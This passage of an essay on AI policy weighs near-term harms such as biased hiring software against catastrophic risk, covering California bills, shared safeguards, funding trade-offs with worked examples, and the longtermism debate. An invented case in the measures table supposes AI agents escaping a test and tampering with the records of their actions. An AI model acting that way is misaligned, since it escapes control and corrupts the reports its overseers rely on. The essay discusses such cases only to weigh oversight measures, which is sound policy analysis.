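Although companies supported SB 53, it was not an industry project. Its sponsors were Secure AI Project and Encode, which are concerned with AI safety and young people's interests, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic inequality (California Legislature, 2025). *SB 53* also includes a plan for public computing power to support "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable" AI. At least some people who care about inequality evidently saw the bill as part of their cause.

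One reply is that a law need not deal with every danger. In The Nation (2024), a defender of SB 1047 compared the complaint to rejecting a bill on wildfires because it does nothing about floods. The writer added that California was considering more than 50 other AI bills that year, many on the risks critics said were neglected.

A stronger reply is that discrimination by employers and lenders was already illegal in 2023, whether or not they used software. But no American statute then required a laboratory to tell anyone that its model might help to make a biological weapon or had slipped out of its control. Legislators who began with catastrophic risk may have been filling the larger gap. If so, the number of new statutes on each kind of harm is a poor measure of how well the law protects people from it.

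This is the best defence of the narrow bills, but it depends on someone enforcing the older laws. Since 2025 federal agencies have largely stopped pursuing disparate impact, which is how software most often discriminates, and New York City's experience suggests that a local rule may not make up for it. Critics are right that people have less protection than the statutes imply, but voting down a bill on catastrophic risk would not give them more. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 in 2024, for example, did not give rejected job applicants a right to see the records.

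## How should limited attention and money be divided?

Some measures would protect both job applicants whom hiring software wrongly rejects and a public that a runaway model might endanger, so lawmakers and funders don't always have to choose between them. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation between factions focused on near-term and long-term artificial intelligence*, suggested three: persuading more AI researchers to care how their work affects society, funding research on safer designs, and passing policies that cover both kinds of problem. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argued that people focused on near-term problems and people focused on long-term ones also have reason to use each other's work. Policies that governments adopt now on privacy or bias could shape what happens much later, and people who work on those problems could use the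 long-term group's forecasts.

### Measures that serve both aims

Incident reporting, independent audits, whistleblower protection and liability could each help address both discrimination and loss of control over AI. The table applies them to two invented cases. In one, hiring software rejects Black applicants more often than equally qualified White ones. In the other, AI agents break out of a test and tamper with the records of what they did.

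| Measure | Biased hiring software | Agents that escape a test |
|---|---|---|
| **Incident reporting** | The employer reports the gap to a regulator, which asks the vendor's other customers to look for it. | The laboratory reports the escape, and other laboratories check whether their agents could do the same. |
| **Independent audits** | An auditor submits matched applications and compares real outcomes for each group. | An auditor reads the agents' logs, tries to provoke the behaviour again and tests the barriers. |
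| **Whistleblower protection** | A data scientist can report that managers buried an unfavourable test. | An engineer can report that managers plan to release the model anyway. |
| **Liability** | Rejected applicants sue for lost wages. | The owners of the computers that the agents broke into sue for the damage. |

Incident reporting works better for escaped AI agents than for biased hiring. Engineers can recognise an escape as a single event, whereas a biased rejection looks like any other rejection until someone compares thousands of them. A reporting law therefore has to make employers calculate selection rates and report large gaps. Without that requirement, the law would formally cover discrimination, but most of the reports filed would be about runaway agents.

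The two camps can share tools for audits. Roytburg and Miller point out that interpretability methods from AI safety are well suited to the audits that ethics researchers want. Karvonen and Marks used such a method to shrink the racial gaps in their hiring tests. Roytburg and Miller also propose shared benchmarks that would require a model to treat groups fairly while resisting jailbreaking (tricks to get past its safeguards). Separate tests could miss a conflict between these aims. For example, if a developer made a model more likely to refuse odd requests, the model might start refusing people who write in African American English more often than others.

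The value of whistleblower protection depends on its wording. A statute that covers only warnings of catastrophe would protect the engineer, but the data scientist would have to rely on ordinary employment law. Extending the statute to reports of any serious breach of the law would help both.

Liability deters a company less as the possible damage grows beyond what the company can pay. Suppose a company worth $100 billion takes a 1 percent risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can lose no more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion. A lawsuit over biased hiring is usually small enough for the vendor to pay in full. Nobody would be left to sue after an extinction, but liability can still discourage the smaller failures that may come before a disaster.

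Much technical research also serves both aims. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers on AI safety and grouped them by the risk they addressed. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, and others with hostile inputs, poor monitoring and badly specified systems. Only a few papers discussed extinction directly. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh worry that defining the field by existential risk may exclude researchers and lead people who doubt the predictions to resist safety measures, though they don't want to play down the risk itself.

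The review's count probably understates the interest in extinction. Its search terms were words beginning with "safe", "robust" and "align", which were bound to return many papers on robustness. The search ended in November 2023 and covered few preprints and no online forums, where much of the discussion of extinction takes place. Still, the review shows that a good deal of safety research is useful even to someone who thinks extinction is impossible. For example, a medical model that fails on unusual data can harm a patient with a rare condition today.

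### Agreement without shared reasons

The camps can support the same measure without agreeing on why it matters. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) borrow the legal idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people set aside a dispute about principles when they are unlikely to settle it soon and share an urgent practical problem. For example, the countries that adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights agreed on a list of rights without agreeing on where rights come from.

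Stix and Maas suggest four areas for such agreements: norms for publishing research that people could misuse, military AI, disinformation, and technology that lets authorities steer people's behaviour. Both camps could support the same restrictions on behavioural steering, one because it threatens citizens' privacy now and the other because a future government could use it to make its own values permanent.

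Stix and Maas also argue that a united community has more influence. Scientists who opposed missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s agreed on concrete goals and helped bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in the early 2000s and, in Stix and Maas's view, missed a chance to influence policy. A few selected cases can't show that unity or disunity caused these outcomes, since the treaty, for example, also needed two governments that wanted it.

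A bigger difficulty is that an agreement may be too vague to produce any policy. Stix and Maas contrast a certification scheme that names particular tests with the principle that developers should "ensure responsible AI development". Both camps could endorse independent audits, then find that one wanted auditors to compare selection rates and the other wanted them to look for deception. Stix and Maas therefore recommend tying agreements to specific actions. They also treat such agreements as temporary, because ending the debate early could prevent both sides from finding a policy they prefer.

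### Where the aims conflict

Some choices leave one side worse off. Developers can release a model openly, so that anyone can download and alter it, or keep it on their own computers and sell access. Karvonen and Marks could correct models from the inside only because they had downloaded them. Open release also lets a health service in a poor country test a model in local languages without asking an American company for permission. But users can remove an open model's safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies if the model turns out to help with biological weapons.

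A compromise is to let approved researchers examine a model's inner workings on the developer's computers. That would satisfy many auditors, but the health service still couldn't run the model independently, and the developer might decide who gets approval. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists the danger of open models among many issues on which people disagree, and stresses that people's combinations of views don't fit neatly into two camps. For example, someone can be torn over open release because they fear both extinction and the power of a few companies.

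Skilled auditors are also scarce. Suppose a regulator employs 12. Examining a hiring product takes two of them three months, and examining one of the most advanced general models takes six of them three months. In a year they can examine 24 hiring products or eight advanced models, so each advanced model they examine means three fewer hiring products. The regulator can train more people, but it still has to decide what the first 12 will do this year.

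### Principles for setting priorities

People use several principles to make such decisions.

| Principle | Advice to a funder | Where it tends to point |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected harm averted** | Multiply each harm by its probability and prevent as much as possible. | Depends on the estimates |
| **Priority to the worst off** | Give extra weight to people who are already disadvantaged. | Mostly present harms |
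| **Repair of past wrongs** | Compensate people whom institutions have wronged. | Present harms |
| **Irreversibility** | Prevent what nobody can undo. | Mostly catastrophe |
| **Strength of evidence** | Prefer harms and remedies that researchers have documented. | Mostly present harms |
| **Tractability** | Work on problems where extra effort makes a difference. | Depends on the remedy |
| **Neglectedness** | Work on problems that few others are funding. | Depends on current spending |

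Bristow and colleagues trace much of the disagreement between AI safety and AI ethics to how likely each side thinks it is that AI will escape control. They also see a difference in values. AI safety research tends to reflect the utilitarian aim of protecting as many people as possible, including future generations, while AI ethics gives more weight to the people who bear the heaviest burdens. Two people could therefore agree on how likely each harm is and still divide a budget differently.

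Repair differs from the other principles because it concerns who owes what to whom. The Dutch government owes money to the parents it wrongly accused, even if the same money could prevent more harm elsewhere. A foundation that had no part in the affair doesn't have that debt. The principle is therefore a strong reason for governments and companies to compensate their own victims, but it is less useful for deciding how an outside donor should divide a grant budget.

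Irreversibility is easy to count twice, because an estimate of expected deaths already includes the permanence of death. It becomes a separate reason to prioritize preventing a disaster when the disaster would also keep people from learning from it or correcting their course. Present harms can be irreversible too, as when a family loses custody of a child or someone dies after an algorithm denies them care.

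Tractability and neglectedness help to estimate how much an extra dollar would achieve:

harm averted per extra dollar = size of the problem × share of it solved by a 1 percent increase in resources × percentage increase in resources that a dollar buys

An extra $1 million increases a $100 million field by 1 percent, but a $1 billion field by only 0.1 percent. If the two fields' problems are equally large and tractable, the money does ten times as much good in the smaller field. Philanthropic grants for AI safety now far exceed the largest pledge for work on present harms, so among foundations neglectedness probably favours present harms. It would have favoured safety when hardly anyone funded it. But neglectedness is a poor guide by itself, since a field can also be small because nobody knows how to make progress.

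### A worked allocation

Here is an invented example. Programme A helps people challenge automated decisions and is certain to avert 200 serious harms. Programme B costs the same and lowers the chance of a disaster that would kill a billion people by one in ten million. Its expected benefit is

1,000,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 100 deaths averted

This is an average over possible futures. B will almost certainly not affect whether the disaster happens, but it has a tiny chance of saving a billion lives. In the table, a serious harm counts the same as a death unless otherwise noted.

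| Assumptions | Programme A | Programme B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimates | 200 | 100 | A |
| B lowers the risk by ten times as much | 200 | 1,000 | B |
| B lowers the risk by a tenth as much | 200 | 10 | A |
| Threefold weight for the disadvantaged people A helps | 600 | 100 | A |
| Tenfold larger effect for B and threefold weight for A | 600 | 1,000 | B |
| B lowers the risk by four in ten million | 200 | 400 | B |
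| The same, with threefold weight for A | 600 | 400 | A |
| Original estimates, but a serious harm counts as a tenth of a death | 20 | 100 | B |

The tenfold change in B's effect reverses the original ranking, whereas the threefold weight increases A's existing lead. The weight alone would reverse the ranking only if B averted between 200 and 600 expected deaths. Even that range is too wide, because a disaster would kill disadvantaged people as well. If half of the people B would save are disadvantaged and count three times as much, B's total doubles, and the weight changes the ranking only when B averts between 200 and 300 expected deaths.

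The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. An analyst might reach one in ten million by multiplying a 1 percent chance of the disaster, a 1 percent chance that it would happen by the route B is meant to block, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that B would block it. If each guess is too low by a factor of just over two, the product is too low by a factor of ten. The last row of the table shows that treating wrongful rejection or lost benefits as equal to death also has a large effect. People who prefer A have to defend treating them as equal or rely on another principle.

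So far the funder has had to choose one programme. In practice it can split its money, and each programme usually achieves less with every extra grant. The people whom A can help most easily get help first, and B's researchers try their best ideas first. Suppose the funder has ten equal grants and each additional grant to a programme averts 20 percent less than the one before. A's grants avert 200, 160, 128 and so on, while B's avert 100, 80, 64 and so on. Giving each grant to whichever programme would use it better produces these divisions:

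| Assumptions | Grants to A | Grants to B |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimates | 7 | 3 |
| B's effect is ten times larger | 1 | 9 |
| Threefold weight for the people A helps | 9 | 1 |
| Both changes | 4 | 6 |

Splitting the money also protects the funder if its estimate is wrong. Giving five grants each to A and B would achieve about 98 percent of the best possible result if the original estimate is right, and 89 percent if B's effect is ten times larger than estimated. Giving all ten to A would achieve 86 percent in the first case but only 20 percent in the second. Giving all ten to B would achieve 43 percent in the first case and 99 percent in the second.

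The case for splitting the money depends on how quickly the benefit of each extra grant falls. If each grant averted only 5 percent less harm than the one before, then under the original estimates all ten should go to A, because A's tenth grant would still avert more harm than B's first. Some programmes also achieve nothing until they reach a certain size, so a grant too small to get them there is wasted.

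### Whittaker's argument about privilege

Meredith Whittaker would object to leaving people like those A helps until last. In the interview that Belshaw reposted, she objects to waiting until a risk threatens the most privileged, because AI systems already threaten or harm low-wage workers, disabled people and many others. Bristow and colleagues note that "existential" in AI ethics can describe a risk to a particular person or community as well as to the species.

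The argument fails as a criticism of the calculation above. Programme B scores 100 because a billion people might die, and the calculation counts a farm worker's death the same as a billionaire's. If the funder ignored the richest 1 percent of the potential victims, the expected toll would fall only from 100 to 99. Proponents of action against catastrophe also don't have to ask anyone to wait, since a funder can support both programmes.

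The argument is much stronger against rules with a high threshold, such as California's SB 53, which sets one at $1 billion of damage from a single incident. If ten products each cost poor families $900 million, none would meet the damage threshold, although the total would be $9 billion. A disaster large enough to meet it would be more likely to affect well-off people too. Such a law makes the harm to someone who loses benefits because of faulty software seem unimportant until it happens to enough people at once.

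Whittaker may also be right about why some dangers get more attention than others. Researchers could test this by comparing coverage of dangers that are expected to do similar harm but threaten different groups. If journalists covered dangers that threatened only poor people much less, that would support her account.

Whittaker also argues that present harms are easier to address, saying of the companies behind them, "We know who the actors are, we know where they live." A regulator can order a named company to change its software, but nobody knows exactly which method would control a future model. This is a better reason to fund programme A than the argument about privilege, though it applies less well to harms with many causes, such as decades of unequal access to medical care.

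### "Big bang, low bar"

Huw Price reaches nearly the opposite conclusion because the stakes are so large. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) gives a slogan to a rule he had already defended with Connelly, that even an unlikely disaster deserves attention if it would be bad enough. He borrows the philosopher Heather Douglas's contrast between hospitals, which accept many false alarms, and criminal courts, which let some guilty people go free to avoid convicting the innocent. In both, the burden of proof depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Since wrongly dismissing an existential risk could lead to billions of deaths, Price puts a much heavier burden of proof on people who dismiss the danger than on those who raise it.

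This is a good argument for investigating a danger, but how probable the danger must be to justify this also depends on how likely the investigation is to help. Suppose an inquiry costs as much as programme A, so funding it means giving up 200 averted harms. If the inquiry has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way to prevent a billion deaths, it is worth the money when the disaster's probability is above 1 in 5,000. If that chance is only one in a million, the disaster's probability has to be above 20 percent, a thousand times higher, even though the possible damage is the same.

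Price considers the objection known as Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises an enormous reward later. However unlikely you think the promise is, the stranger can name a reward large enough to make paying look worthwhile. If tiny probabilities of huge outcomes can always take priority, anyone willing to invent a large enough outcome can control the budget. Price replies that people should rely on experts to judge such claims, and that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny.

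That reply gives a reason to take the danger seriously, but it doesn't fully justify programme B. Even if the disaster has a 10 percent chance of happening, B lowers it only to 9.99999 percent. Eliminating the risk would take a million such programmes whose effects added up. A programme can be worthwhile despite a small effect, just as wearing a seat belt on one trip is worthwhile though it lowers the chance of death by very little. But researchers know from studying many crashes that seat belts work. The objection remains serious for any programme whose tiny effect nobody can check.

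Experts can also disagree widely about technology they know well. Price reports that NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure in the space shuttle, while the agency's engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Those figures differ by a factor of a thousand, even though NASA had already built and flown the shuttle. Estimates about AI systems that don't exist yet are unlikely to be more reliable, which is a reason to spend some of the money on better evidence before committing the rest.

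Price accepts that funders have to make choices, but he doesn't conclude that catastrophic risks should get the whole budget. He recommends studying short-term and long-term risks together to avoid inefficient specialisation.

### The critique of longtermism

The calculation so far counts only people who would die in the disaster. Longtermists also count people who would never be born because of it, which changes the result far more than a threefold weight does. Suppose the disaster would kill all 8 billion people alive and prevent a trillion future lives. Lowering its probability by one in ten million would avert 800 expected deaths and preserve 100,000 expected future lives. By this count, programme B would be about 500 times better than programme A.

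Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres reject the values behind this reasoning. They use the acronym TESCREAL for a group of seven outlooks that includes longtermism and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. In their summary on DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they trace much of the drive to build artificial general intelligence (a system with broadly human-level abilities or better) to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that the movement behind it still has discriminatory attitudes and uses the language of safety to evade accountability while its systems harm marginalised groups. Torres adds that longtermism could justify neglecting or even harming people alive today for the sake of future ones.

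We can't tell whether a model will escape control from a movement's history or from the resemblance between AI warnings and religious end-times stories. The moral objection is more relevant to the budget. If a funder counts a trillion possible people equally with existing ones, even a small guessed probability of future harm can outweigh almost any present injustice.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan replies that longtermists seldom act this way. Large longtermist funders, such as Coefficient Giving, divide their money between present and future people. Brennan compares this to picking the lowest apples from many trees instead of stripping the best tree bare. People who care about climate change also give weight to future generations. A world with less poverty and war would probably handle new dangers better. Brennan therefore thinks the real disagreement is about facts, because people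 who expect AI to cause extinction within 30 years will worry about it whatever their philosophy.

The worked example partly supports this. If future lives aren't counted, B scores 800 for preventing extinction and A scores 200, so a funder can reject longtermism and still put catastrophe first. But if B reduces the risk by only a tenth as much, it scores 80, and a funder will prefer it only if they count future lives. Brennan's climate change example also shows that values can matter. Using one philosopher's estimate of a 1 in 1,000 chance that climate change causes extinction, Brennan suggests that longtermists should consider a temporary ban on aeroplanes, while others should perhaps give the climate somewhat more priority than it gets now.

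Diminishing returns don't guarantee a mixed portfolio either. If the first grant to B does 500 times as much good as the first grant to A, and each further grant to B does 20 percent less good than the one before, B would get 28 grants before A got its first. Longtermist funders who support present people must therefore believe that good opportunities run out much faster than this, or give future lives less than full weight. Either view is reasonable, but the second accepts part of Torres's objection.

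### Who should decide?

No formula can settle how to weigh a wrongful arrest against a small change in the risk of extinction, so it matters who decides. Lazar and Nelson (2023) raised this question in *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science* as governments were setting their research priorities. They noted reports that AI companies were investing in safety research while cutting teams that dealt with harms from current systems. They called the mainly technical agenda inadequate and asked for a sociotechnical approach, which considers a system together with the people and institutions around it. They argue that making AI safe includes reducing risks to human rights, social justice and democracy, in a passage that Albergotti (2024) quotes in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*.

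Alondra Nelson had already led work on the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) says the blueprint's section on safe systems included independent audits and protection against discrimination. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for more than a decade, told Albergotti that preventing extinction and making bank loans fair are different problems and need different names. Albergotti agrees that no single agency can deal with every effect of AI. He imagines an American workplace safety agency that also had to retrain laid-off workers and cut carbon emissions, and worries that mixing political disputes over diversity with work on bioweapons would make both harder.

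Both sides could cite the British government's decision to drop bias from its AI institute's work. Albergotti could argue that a separate body for discrimination would have been safer, and Nelson that a narrow definition of safety made it easier to abandon people who face discrimination. Bristow and colleagues suggest giving each concern to a different team within a broader institution. That seems sensible if each team has its own budget, since otherwise a single director could move all the auditors to one problem.

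It would help to separate questions of fact from questions of value. Virologists and security researchers can estimate whether programme B would work, and people who have studied benefits systems can estimate what programme A would achieve. None of them has special authority to decide whether a disadvantaged person's loss should count three times as much, or whether possible future people count at all. A public panel could choose those weights, and the funder could publish them with the experts' estimates so that anyone could see how each assumption affected the funding.

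The separation can't be complete. Before experts can count serious harms, somebody has to decide whether losing a month's benefits is serious. Officials also choose which experts to ask, and a panel of only model developers may never learn how hard it is to appeal an automated decision. The McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, which co-hosted a 2023 workshop for the two research communities, noted afterward that much work on AI safety leaves out community advocacy groups. These groups can find problems that laboratory tests miss.

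Bristow and colleagues also recommend public assemblies and other democratic processes, and mention a grant programme funded by OpenAI. Company money can pay for useful experiments, but a company shouldn't choose the participants or the questions when the answers could restrict its products. Even a well-run national assembly would leave out many of the people affected by AI. A Dutch assembly could include parents from the childcare benefits affair, but not a farmer in Malawi who would share the risk of a disaster that starts in California, or anyone not yet born.
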